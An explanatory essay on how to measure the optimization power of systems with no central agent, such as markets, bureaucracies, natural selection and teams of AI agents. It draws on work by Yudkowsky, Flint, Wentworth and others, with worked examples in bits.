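# Measuring the optimization power of distributed systems with no central agent

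## What optimization power means when no one is in charge

Optimization power measures how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed it in *Optimization* (2008) to quantify "the power of a mind or mindlike process". It also applies to systems in which no member chooses the result, though it is harder to apply there.

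The food supply of a large city is an old example. Farmers, hauliers, wholesalers and shopkeepers each look after their own part of the business, and there is bread in the shops each morning even though none of them decides how much the city will eat that day or who will bring it. Almost any random rearrangement of the same lorries, crates and working hours would leave people hungry, so the system is steering towards something. To compare how strongly it steers with a tax office or a group of AI programs, we need a common unit. We also need to specify what it steers towards. This could be feeding residents or making profitable sales, which are different goals in any district where people are hungry and have no money.

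A distributed system has many interacting members, none of which chooses the overall outcome. A member may be a trader, an official, a firm or an AI agent (a program that takes actions on its own to complete a task).

### Outcomes, orderings and bits

Quantifying steering starts with a probability distribution, which gives every possible outcome a probability so that the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome ordering then ranks the outcomes from worse to better. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to Optimization*, requires that any two outcomes be comparable, though they may tie, and that if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A. The ordering does not have to be a preference in anyone's mind, and a distributed system may have no mind to hold one.

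Altair gives the example of three coin flips, ranked by the number of heads. Only one of the eight equally likely results has three heads, so the chance of doing that well is 1 in 8. Halving 1 three times gives 1/8, and each halving counts as one bit, so three heads score 3 bits. Four of the eight results have at least two heads, so two heads score 1 bit. One head scores about 0.19 bits, because seven of the eight results are at least that good, and no heads scores zero.

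Even 20 bits corresponds to a chance of about one in a million. As an invented example, suppose a random shuffle of lorries and crates would feed any one district of the city with probability 1/8, independently of the others. Feeding ten districts at once would then count for 30 bits, or about one chance in a billion.

Unlike the coins, a city doesn't come with known probabilities, so someone has to specify how likely the various outcomes would have been if the system had not acted, or if its members had acted at random. These probabilities are the baseline, and the score depends heavily on them. Altair imagines space probes that land on a planet under thick cloud, roll long distances wherever they land, and gather in clusters. The clustering looks very improbable to someone who doesn't know that craters cover the ground, but it earns almost no bits against a baseline that includes them.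 Given a baseline, optimization power is how improbable it would be, without the system's influence, to get an outcome at least as good as the actual one.

An ordering ranks a fed city above a hungry one, but doesn't show how much better it is. A utility function does, by assigning a number to each outcome. These numbers matter when someone has to choose under uncertainty. Suppose one plan is certain to feed nine of a city's ten districts, while another has a 90% chance of feeding all ten and a 10% chance of feeding none. The plans tie if utility is the number of districts fed, but the certain plan is better if leaving the whole city unfed is a catastrophe, so the ordering alone isn't enough to choose between them. Altair's measure works without a utility function because it scores an outcome that has already happened.

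### Agency, intelligence and wealth

Optimization here means only that outcomes move up an ordering. Agency requires more, because an agent chooses an action for the effects it expects, and so needs some model of the world. Altair's crater carries probes to its lowest point without any such model. A rocket programmed to bring rock samples back to Earth has sensors and a computer, and it reaches a far narrower target.

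One reader objected that a solar flare would probably count as an optimization process under this definition. Altair more or less agreed, and replied that agents are a subclass of optimizers, that the really dangerous AIs will belong to that subclass, and that the broader class is the place to begin. The definition is loose enough to include balls rolling downhill, but this is useful for studying distributed systems because one can ask how far a market shifts outcomes without first settling whether it has beliefs.

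In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. By that measure, he called evolution stupid by human standards, because it needed a planet's worth of organisms and billions of years, where engineers need far less time and material. A commenter supported this kind of correction by pointing out that if resources are ignored, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, starts instead from the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. A high score requires doing well on a wide range of tasks, so the bread supply would score badly, however many bits of optimization power it has for supplying bread.

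A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) asked how the measure differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. The raw score does not distinguish them. An heir who pays for a house gets a very improbable arrangement of bricks, but an architect and a building crew did most of the arranging. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The Mistake of Conflating Intelligence and Power* that power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. If Patel is right, a good part of what people credit to powerful individuals is the output of the organizations around them. Yudkowsky conceded something similar about engineering when he wrote that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science".

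A force can be powerful without optimizing anything. A flood, for example, can rearrange a whole town without moving it higher in any ranking of outcomes that anyone would have written down beforehand.

### What it means to have no central agent

A market is an easy example of a system with no central agent. Each trader chooses their own trades, and all the trades together determine prices and the final distribution of goods. A dominant firm or a central bank can shift the result considerably, so even in a market the absence of a central agent is a matter of degree.

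The minister or director at the top of a bureaucracy signs the budget, appoints people and answers for what goes wrong. But the outcomes the public sees, such as which applications succeed and how long a permit takes, come from hundreds of officials applying rules to cases the head never sees. The person responsible for an outcome may not have chosen it, and measurement depends on who chose it. A minister who personally orders a road closed has chosen that outcome, but nobody chose to let permit times drift from three weeks to five months under four ministers who all wanted them shorter.

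Groups of AI agents can be of either type. Genewein and colleagues contrast "centrally steered homogeneous collectives" with self-organizing markets of varied agents, and say it is still unclear how best to organize such groups. They use the term *group agency* for cases where a "super-agent" emerges from many interacting agents, whether or not anything orchestrates them. A program that hands out tasks and selects the results may well be a central agent, and the bureaucracy test applies to it, which means checking whether it chooses the outcomes or only passes work along.

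Developers can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, which no one can do with the members of a human organization. A thousand members of a distributed system may therefore have the same dispositions. They could all tend to act the same way without orders or communication, and an observer might mistake this similarity for central control.

### Natural selection as a measured case

Evolution has no one in charge, and biologists have been measuring it since at least the 1960s. Altair calls it "extremely decentralized", and it has no explicit target. Its members are organisms that feed, breed and die, and eyes improved even though none of these organisms was trying to improve them.

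Selection that removes half of a population can at most double the probability of drawing a given type, which is a gain of one bit. For example, suppose half of a very large population has blue eyes and half has brown, and every brown-eyed animal dies without young. The chance that a randomly drawn animal has blue eyes rises from 1/2 to 1, which is the maximum gain. The limit holds because the survivors make up half the original population, so no type can hold more than twice its previous share. The gain is smaller if some deaths are due to bad luck.

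In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky described two parents who have sixteen children, of whom two survive to breed. This provides 3 bits of selection, which all the traits under selection have to share. He calculated that useful human DNA could fill at most 25 megabytes, but reported that his own simulation did not support the calculation.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates and defends a general limit that Robert Worden published in 1995. The limit caps the information a species can gain per generation, over the long run, at roughly the base-2 logarithm of half the average number of offspring per pair. The cap is 1 bit per generation for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. Worden counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. A species gains one bit when it goes from mixed eye colours to all blue, or when the spread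 of its body weights narrows from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5.

The true rate can exceed the cap for short periods. If moles lost their eyes because a single gene switched off eye development, their descendants might recover the whole organ within a few generations. But the rate should usually be much lower than the cap. Worden gives the example of a new trait that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%, reached in ten stages of 4 bits each. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, which comes to 0.03 bits per generation.

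The physicist David MacKay disagreed. In his model, each of G positions in the genome is good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Among random genomes that number varies by something like the square root of G, so removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount. Sexual recombination then restores the variation for the next round. The gain is on the order of √G bits per generation, or about 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits. Without sex, MacKay's model also gives about one bit per generation.

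Worden replies that fitness does not add up like this, since a chain of chemical reactions with one broken link is useless however good the other links are. MacKay had objected that Worden's model makes an animal's chance of having young depend on its genes alone and ignores competition. Worden calls that objection a red herring but grants that his own proof is not rigorous.

Much of the quarrel dissolves in Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and Maintenance of Information in Evolution*. They compare the probabilities of different populations with selection operating against the probabilities with selection switched off, and call the difference, in bits, the accumulated information. (The quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.) Their bound on the gain in one generation is

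$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,C$$

where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual species, or 2 where selection acts on the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection: how far the drawing of one parent departs from a random draw. In symbols, C = Σ x·w·log₂w, where x is the share of each genotype and w its fitness relative to the average. When half the population leaves no young and the other half does equally well, the survivors have w = 2, and C comes to ½ × 2 × 1, or one bit.

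The old figure of one bit still holds for a single draw, but a generation involves N or 2N draws. Whether those draws add up to more than one bit depends on the strength of selection. Suppose a useful gene starts as a single copy among N individuals and would take over by luck with probability 1/N. If only its carriers can breed, it takes over at once, and the population gains one bit for each bit of cost. Under very weak selection, the gain approaches N bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because it determines the path the population takes as well as where it ends up. Hledík and colleagues attribute the much tighter limits in earlier work by Worden and others to the use of deterministic models, which leave out chance.

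Their bound assumes a standard population model but not MacKay's additive fitness, and it gives only a maximum. With 10,000 breeding individuals, two selected parents and a cost of 0.03 bits, it would allow 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

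One of their simulations followed 40 individuals with 1,000 genetic sites, where each good variant raised fitness by 1%. Selection held the population 88 bits away from chance using 0.0012 bits per generation. Each site contributed only about 0.088 bits, so anyone inspecting a single site would hardly have noticed selection. A distributed system such as a market or an office may likewise steer outcomes strongly while each of its parts, looked at separately, seems close to random.

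These bits differ slightly from those in the coin flips, because Hledík and colleagues compare two whole distributions, while the coin score measures only how likely it was to do at least as well. The two agree when a process makes the single best outcome certain. Biologists start with advantages that nobody has for a city or a ministry. Their theory of how a population drifts without selection provides the baseline, and reproductive success usually provides the ordering. There are exceptions, since *Optimization* mentions gene variants that beat one another in a circle and so can't be ranked from worst to best.

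For a market, a bureaucracy or a group of AI agents, an investigator has to build each of these pieces, and the order of work affects the answer. The investigator first draws the boundary, deciding for example whether a bank's regulator is part of the system or part of its surroundings. The ordering is next, and the investigator should settle it before looking at the result because, as Altair warns, one can always declare whatever a system did to be its goal and call the system a powerful optimizer. The baseline and the score come after that. A high score can still be an accident, so the next step is to test whether supposing a goal helps to predict what the system does, before applying the measures to real markets, offices and AI agents.

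## Drawing the boundary and testing whether the system optimizes

A good boundary includes whatever keeps restoring an outcome, and little else. Judging a boundary therefore requires a test of whether the things inside it do restore the outcome. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) offers a definition that can serve as this test. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a broad range of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed on the way. The broad range is called the basin of attraction.

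Flint imagines a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. The crew eventually builds a house that matches the blueprint. If someone pulls down a wall at night, the crew puts it back up the next day. But a disturbance that kills the workers or ruins the materials pushes the system out of its basin of attraction, and the house won't get built.

The chamber holds both the workers and the house because Flint studies whole systems and does not ask which part does the optimizing. He compares that question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A tree cut off at the trunk can grow a new trunk, though no part of the tree optimizes the rest. This makes the definition a good fit for distributed systems, which may have no single part that does the optimizing.

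This test also differs from Yudkowsky's measure, which depends on how improbable the final arrangement is. A line of a thousand standing dominoes is very improbable, but once the dominoes fall they stay down, unless the boundary includes a person who sets them up again.

Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how cleanly the part that optimizes can be separated from the part it works on. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. A robot that moves a vase has high duality and retargetability, since changing a few numbers in its memory would make it move the vase somewhere else. A tree has almost no duality and is hard to retarget, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells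 at once.

### The perturbation test

To turn the definition into a test, an investigator names the variables to watch and writes down the target set. The investigator then pushes the system out of that set and records whether it returns, how long it takes and how large a push it can recover from.

One successful return is little evidence of the basin's size. Flint's short program finds the square root of 2 by starting from a guess of 1 and correcting it repeatedly. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Flint lists every number the computer can store as a possible starting point, but the code as printed has a smaller basin. From −1 it settles on −1.414, and from 30 each correction overshoots by more than the last until the numbers become too large to store. So a test should push the system in several directions and by different amounts.

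A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that the definition doesn't need to mention disturbances, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point. Researchers who aren't allowed to interfere with a real market can therefore use days that happened to start in different states instead of deliberate pushes.

As a control, the investigator also has to compare the system's return to its target with what would have happened if the system had not responded. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) applies Flint's ideas to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbours. It defines a pattern as robust within a set of surroundings if the pattern reaches its target from every one of them. The essay at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because stray live cells soon die and leave it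 empty again. It later dropped the example because stray cells die around any finite pattern, so every such pattern would have passed. Similarly, if a frost doubles the price of lettuce for a week, the price may come down only because the frost is over.

### The swap test

When an outcome returns, the perturbation test doesn't show who or what restored it. The swap test replaces some members and checks whether the overall outcome changes. If the outcome stays the same, it probably depends more on rules, stocks and incentives than on any one member. Andrew Critch calls processes whose outcomes persist in this way robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs). If replacing a single member changes the outcome, that member may be a central agent.

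The replacement has to differ in some relevant way, so swapping one copy of an AI agent for an identical copy tests nothing. Even with a different replacement, an unchanged outcome does not rule out that the original component was optimizing. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan argues that something can be optimizing for a goal even though the goal would have done just as well without it. For example, if a dealer holds a price steady while a rival stands ready to do the same, removing the dealer would not move the price.

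### Three invented cases

The following market, office and team of AI agents are illustrations, and all their numbers are made up.

In a vegetable market, 40 traders usually end up selling tomatoes at about £10 a crate. The target set is any price between £9.50 and £10.50. One morning the organizer posts a false opening price of £14. Buyers wait, sellers lower their prices, and by ten o'clock the price is back near £10. On another morning the organizer posts £40, the buyers go home, and the market does not recover that day. Withholding a third of the tomatoes would be a poor test, because scarcer tomatoes should cost more and we would not expect the price to return to £10. When the organizer replaces ten traders with newcomers who have the same stock and the same orders to fill, the price still ends near £10. But one wholesaler, who owns 60% of the tomatoes, comes close to being a central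 agent for them, because a successor who would rather dump crates than sell them cheaply moves the price to £13.

A permit office takes about 30 days to decide an application and says it works as fast as it can. When 200 extra applications push the wait to 45 days, overtime brings it back to 30 within two months, which fits the office's claim. Then a temporary team clears the backlog and the wait falls to ten days. The regular staff could keep it there, since they had been keeping pace with new applications all along, but it drifts back up to 30. The target set seems to lie around 30 days, which is also the legal deadline. An investigator who only added work would have missed this. The wait also returns to about 30 days after the director is replaced, and after half the caseworkers are replaced and the new ones have learned the job. When the legislature shortens the deadline to 20 days, the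 wait settles near 20.

The third case is a team of six AI agents writing a program, with one planner, four coders and one tester. The target set is every version of the program that passes all 500 tests. An engineer deletes a finished module, and the team rewrites it within an hour. She can save the state of the whole team and rerun the same hour a hundred times, with and without the deletion, which nobody can do with a market or an office. Replacing one coder with a different model changes little. Replacing the planner noticeably changes what the program does for its users, though it still passes the tests. So the planner may well be a central agent for what the program does, but not for passing the tests.

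### Balls, gases and bottle caps

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. *Defining optimization*, a page on the Dovetail research wiki, also counts such cases as optimization, as does Altair. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. The ball recovers from a shove, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier.

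The reviewer who found the redundancy thought this was too broad, because it would also count pandemics and runaway global warming as optimization. In the reviewer's account, an agent also learns, so it can steer towards its goal without knowing beforehand what kind of world it is in. Pushing a system off target does not test for learning. Causal tests for agents come closer, because they check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

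A gas in a sealed box spreads out from whichever corner it starts in, and spreads out again if someone squeezes it back into a corner. It easily passes the perturbation test, but its target set isn't small. With 100 molecules, each in the left or right half of the box, about 96% of all arrangements have between 40 and 60 on the left. Flint makes a similar argument about the universe as it moves towards maximum disorder, and concludes that it is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

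The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A bottle holds water far more reliably with a cap than without one, so the cap would count as an optimizer under a definition that only checks whether an outcome does better with the object present. Flint's definition excludes it because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is as large as the basin. A water molecule placed outside the bottle also has no tendency to go back in.

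Filan's other example is his liver. He would earn nothing without it, but it isn't optimizing his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the question of whether the liver is the optimizer need not have an answer. Filan would prefer a definition based on internal workings, so that someone could tell from a program's source code whether it optimizes before running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had found such a definition. A market has no source code to read, so a test of whether it optimizes has to rely mostly on its behaviour.

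### How small is a small target set?

The gas suggests a measure. If B is the basin and T the target set, and the vertical bars count configurations, then the narrowing in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{|B|}{|T|}$$

The gas scores about 0.05 bits. A device that reliably gathered all 100 molecules in the left half would score 100 bits, since only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements has every molecule there. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* presents the same idea as a reduction in entropy, from a broad initial distribution to a narrow final one. The two calculations agree if all configurations in the basin are equally likely at the start and all configurations in the target set are equally likely at the end.

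The ratio is easy to inflate. Suppose the market hall has 50 light switches and a caretaker turns them all off each night. Including the switches in the description multiplies the basin by 2⁵⁰ and leaves the size of the target set unchanged, which adds 50 bits even though trading hasn't improved. The ratio also depends on the scale of measurement. A price that can start anywhere between £1 and £100 and ends between £10 and £11 has narrowed by 6.6 bits when measured in pounds, but by 5.6 bits on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance.

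*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* leaves the size measure open. Its candidates include the number of configurations, the number of live cells, and the length of the shortest program that describes the set. A ratio can still compare two systems fairly if the investigator describes both with the same variables and scale, chosen before seeing the results. Even then, counting every configuration equally amounts to assuming that all are equally likely, which is already a baseline.

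### Where to draw the boundary

Suppose a ferry company raises its fare by 30%. Passengers complain, a regulator orders a cut, and within a year the fare is back where it was. If the boundary is drawn around the company alone, the fare fails the perturbation test, because nothing inside the company brings it back down and the regulator's order counts as an outside disturbance. The fare passes if the boundary also includes the passengers and the regulator, since the order is then part of the system's recovery.

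Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose a way to find boundaries from data. They treat an individual as anything that carries information from its own past into its own future. Their tool is mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that knowing another removes. If S and E are the present states of the system and its environment, and S′ is the system's next state, then

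$$I(S'; S, E) = I(S'; S) + I(S'; E \mid S)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the system's present state predicts its next state. The second measures how much the environment adds to that prediction. In an earlier paper with the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) treat a high second term as a sign that the investigator has picked the wrong unit.

In a simplified version of the ferry example, passengers either complain or keep quiet each month, with equal probability. The regulator's order follows the complaints one month later, and the fare follows the order a month after that. The weather, which is unrelated, is either wet or dry and matches the previous month's 70% of the time.

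| Inside the boundary | Bits predicted from inside | Bits added from outside | Inside bits per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fare and orders | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fare, orders and complaints | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Fare, orders, complaints and weather | 2.12 | 0 | 0.53 |

The second column keeps rising even when the weather is added to the system. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their individuality scores never fall as the system grows, so finding an exact boundary requires some penalty for size. Dividing by the number of variables gives the sensible answer here, but it can fail. If the weather were replaced by an unrelated switch that someone flips every month, the switch would add a whole bit, because each position predicts the next, and raise the average to 0.75.

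There are also many possible boundaries to try. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to split n variables into a system and an environment, which is over a million for 20 variables. Krakauer and colleagues widen the boundary step by step and track how the scores change, instead of trying every split.

A measure that predicts a system's future only from its own present can miss some systems altogether. Suppose a sale goes through only if buyer and seller name the same one of two prices, and each picks at random. Neither choice alone helps predict whether there will be a sale, but the two together determine it. This is synergy, or information that the members carry only jointly. To catch such cases, Krakauer and colleagues use another score, I(S′; S | E), which measures how much the system's present adds to the prediction once the environment is known.

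The best boundary can also change. In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) simulated species that mutate and help or harm one another, and divided each group's score by its size. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. Near the mutation rate at which stable populations disappear, single species scored highest. These results are averages from a simulated ecosystem, but they give some reason to check whether a boundary that suits a market on an ordinary day still suits it in a panic.

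A system can score high without steering towards anything. In the simplified ferry example, the fare only repeats the passengers' coin flips two months late. A low score can be just as misleading. A fare that never moves scores zero because it leaves no uncertainty to remove, however firmly the regulator holds it in place. In both cases, the investigator has to disturb the system to find out whether it is optimizing.

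Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proposes using disturbances to find boundaries in cellular automata, which are grids like the Game of Life. One region transmits to a later one if, for at least three quarters of all possible changes to the first, an observer could work out the change from the second with only a few extra bits of information. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can produce identical records and still contain different individuals. Exact copies are the simplest reason to look beyond the records, because their contents are identical but a disturbance to one need not reach the other. Similarly, if changing the instructions of one of a thousand copies of an AI agent leaves the other 999 as they were, the copies are separate members, even if their answers look alike in the logs.

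## Choosing the goal against which the system is scored

Disturbing a system can show which outcomes it returns to, but an investigator still has to decide which outcomes count as better. A system may have its own ranking of outcomes, in a law, a charter or the shared wishes of its members. Otherwise, the investigator can infer a ranking from the system's behavior or impose one from outside.

A system's stated goal, the goal its behaviour suggests, and an outsider's goal can rank the same outcomes very differently. The permit office in the previous section says it works as fast as it can, so by its stated goal a 10-day wait is better than a 30-day one. Its behaviour suggested a target near the legal deadline, and a 10-day wait would miss that target. A resident who worries about unsafe buildings might ignore speed and rank each year by how few of them the office approved.

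Each way of choosing the goal has a drawback. An organization may write its stated aims, including official performance targets, mostly for show. Inferring a goal from behaviour is too easy, because every behaviour fits some utility function. An imposed ordering of outcomes depends on the values of whoever imposes it.

A small example shows how much the choice of goal matters. Suppose three loaves can be divided between Ann and Ben, and any loaf that neither of them gets goes stale. There are ten possible outcomes, which we assume for simplicity would be equally likely without the system. The table gives the score in bits under three orderings of these outcomes.

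| Ann's and Ben's loaves | Total loaves | Unanimity | Ann's loaves × Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Under unanimity, an outcome is at least as good as another only if neither person has fewer loaves. Giving everything to Ann then gets the highest possible score, because any other outcome would leave her with less. If the goal is instead the product of the two people's loaves, the same outcome scores zero. Unanimity also leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, such as 3 and 0 against 1 and 1, so it doesn't provide the complete ordering that Altair's measure requires.

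### What a competitive market maximizes

Economists usually judge a market by whether its outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no possible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. By the first welfare theorem, every equilibrium of a perfectly competitive market is Pareto efficient. The theorem assumes that there is a market for everything people care about, that buyers and sellers are well informed and take prices as given, and that no trade harms or helps bystanders.

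The proof is short when people only exchange goods they already have. Suppose another way of sharing out the goods would make Ann better off and leave nobody worse off. Ann would have bought her new bundle if she could have afforded it, so it must cost more than her budget. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their present one, or they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. Together the new bundles would cost more than all the goods in the market, which is impossible because they consist of the same goods.

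Takashi Negishi went further and showed that an equilibrium maximizes a particular sum. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), he gives each consumer i a utility function Uᵢ and a weight αᵢ, and proves that a competitive equilibrium is a maximum of

$$\sum_i \alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

where λᵢ is the marginal utility of income, or how much one more pound would add to that consumer's utility. The proof assumes that extra consumption brings no increasing benefit to consumers, and that larger firms have no cost advantage over smaller ones.

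To find the weights, Negishi starts with any set of them and works out the allocation that maximizes the weighted sum, along with the corresponding prices. At those prices, some consumers' bundles will cost less than their income and others' bundles will cost more. He raises the weights of consumers with money left over, lowers the weights of those who have overspent, and proves that some set of weights, the one corresponding to the market equilibrium, balances every budget.

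Rich people usually get larger weights, because an extra pound matters less to them. If utility is the logarithm of lifetime wealth, as in an example from Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on these weights, each person's weight is their wealth. Someone with £90,000 then counts nine times as much as someone with £10,000. An extra pound would give the poorer person nine times as much utility, but the weights cancel this, so moving a pound from rich to poor doesn't raise the weighted sum. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) has a similar case, where total income is 3 and a consumer with weight α ends up with an income of 3α.

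Some markets also maximize a single product of people's utilities. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) describe a well-known result for dividing goods when utilities are concave and homogeneous (homogeneous roughly means that doubling everything a person has doubles their utility). The competitive equilibrium is then the allocation with the highest geometric mean of utilities, weighted by each person's budget. With equal budgets, this resembles multiplying Ann's loaves by Ben's.

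So a competitive market does have something like a goal, but it's a strange one to use for a score. If a fire destroys half the wealth of one district, the equilibrium and the weights both change, and the market still scores perfectly because the new equilibrium maximizes the new weighted sum. It would also score perfectly if it left penniless people hungry. The weights are more useful if the investigator calculates them once, for a competitive benchmark, and then holds them fixed. The investigator can then measure how much a cartel or a tax lowers the weighted sum, though that sum still counts rich people more.

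### A market that cannot be exploited but has no utility function

A weighted sum of utilities ranks ways of dividing goods among people. A single utility function for the market's total stock of goods would be simpler, but John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that markets don't behave as if they had one, even though no one can trade with them repeatedly and leave them with less than they started with. Writers on AI safety have often argued that any system that doesn't behave as if it had a utility function can be exploited in this way.

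Suppose Alice and Bob are the only traders in a market for peppers and mushrooms. If p and m are the quantities a trader owns, their utilities are

$$U_A = \log_{10} p + \log_{100} m, \qquad U_B = \log_{100} p + \log_{10} m$$

Doubling her peppers is worth as much to Alice as quadrupling her mushrooms, and Bob's tastes are the reverse.

The market as a whole holds 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and a stranger offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns almost everything, she effectively decides for the market, and she accepts because the trade would raise her utility from about 7.23 to 7.26. If Bob owns almost everything, he refuses because it would lower his utility from about 6.84 to 6.63. The stock and the offer are the same in both cases, so no utility function for the total stock can explain both answers. It would have to rank the new stock both above and below the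 old one.

You can't always tell from the price who is rich. When Alice owns nearly all of this stock, the equilibrium price is three peppers per mushroom. The price is also three in a market where Bob owns nearly everything and the stock is 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. In that market, Bob turns the stranger down. Wentworth calls the distribution of wealth a hidden variable inside the market.

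Nevertheless, no series of trades can leave this market with fewer peppers and no more of anything else. Alice and Bob may rearrange their goods between themselves when an offer comes in, but they accept it only if neither ends up worse off. Both are therefore at least as well off after any number of trades as at the start, whereas losing peppers and gaining nothing would leave at least one of them worse off.

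Wentworth compares this to a committee that must agree unanimously before it changes anything. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings, but one of them would veto any swap of one topping for the other, so they keep whichever they have. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, although it may need many members.

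One reply is that the investigator chose the wrong outcomes. If the market's utility function ranked who owns what, the pepper trade would count as two different trades, one for Alice and one for Bob. Wentworth answers that the members of a market never spontaneously decide to redistribute their wealth among themselves, so there is no preference between distributions. Negishi's weights could rank the distributions, but those weights come from the market's initial distribution.

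In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of committees like this would do better to make contracts with one another until the group's preferences were complete. Suppose Alice and Bob know that a coin toss will decide which of two offers they receive. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. They can't pay each other afterwards. If each keeps a veto, whoever would lose the dollar blocks the offer and both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain $499,999.50.

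The agreement has to hold after the coin lands, when one member would rather break it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated. An enforceable contract solves it, and an endless series of similar offers may too. Members that are near copies of each other may also cooperate, since each can expect the other to make the same decision. Without any of these, members such as strangers in a vegetable market might agree on very little.

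A few months earlier, the philosopher Elliott Thornley had questioned in *There are no coherence theorems* whether incomplete preferences lead to losses at all. He distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg, in which case they have a preferential gap.

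Gaps in preferences seem to let an agent trade its way to a worse option. Suppose a diner prefers a large pepperoni pizza to a small one but has a gap between either of these and a mushroom pizza. The diner might swap the large pepperoni for the mushroom, and then the mushroom for the small pepperoni, which is worse than the original. Thornley points out that nothing forces the second swap. A diner who never takes anything worse than an option they previously turned down will avoid this outcome without acting against any preference.

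Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answers Wentworth and Lorell by proving that an agent can avoid both accepting sure losses and passing up sure gains if it plans ahead and rules out any plan that another available plan clearly beats. In the coin-toss example, this would exclude a plan to refuse both offers, because Alice and Bob both expect to do better by accepting either. A critic commented that such an agent picks one of its possible sets of complete preferences at the start and acts on it from then on. Petersen thinks an agent's actual choice does not show that the alternatives were impermissible.

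The proofs concern a single agent that can plan, which a market isn't. Alice and Bob need some agreement even to follow a common plan, but it can be much narrower than a ranking of every possible outcome. An investigator therefore shouldn't infer that a market has complete preferences from the fact that they would be profitable. If the members have signed contracts that fix how one person's loss counts against another's gain, those contracts supply an ordering. Without such contracts, the investigator can score outcomes by unanimity or calculate a separate score for each member.

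### Inferring a market's goal from what it buys

Economists' standard way to infer a goal from a market's behaviour is to look for a representative agent, an imaginary person whose choices match the total choices of everyone in the market. If the market had such an agent, the investigator could use its utility function as the market's outcome ordering.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains why this usually fails. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied excess demand, the amount people want to buy at given prices minus the amount they already have. They showed that assuming ordinary, well-behaved consumers guarantees only three properties of total excess demand: it changes without jumps as prices change, its total value is zero, and it depends only on relative prices.

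In Debreu's version, some population of ordinary consumers will produce any function with these three properties, however odd its shape, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. The whole population may therefore choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, which no textbook consumer would do. There may also be several equilibria, and prices needn't return to any of them after a disturbance. Kirman mentions Yves Balasko's objection that what economists know about demand near a zero price rules out many of the odd functions, but doesn't think it changes the basic point.

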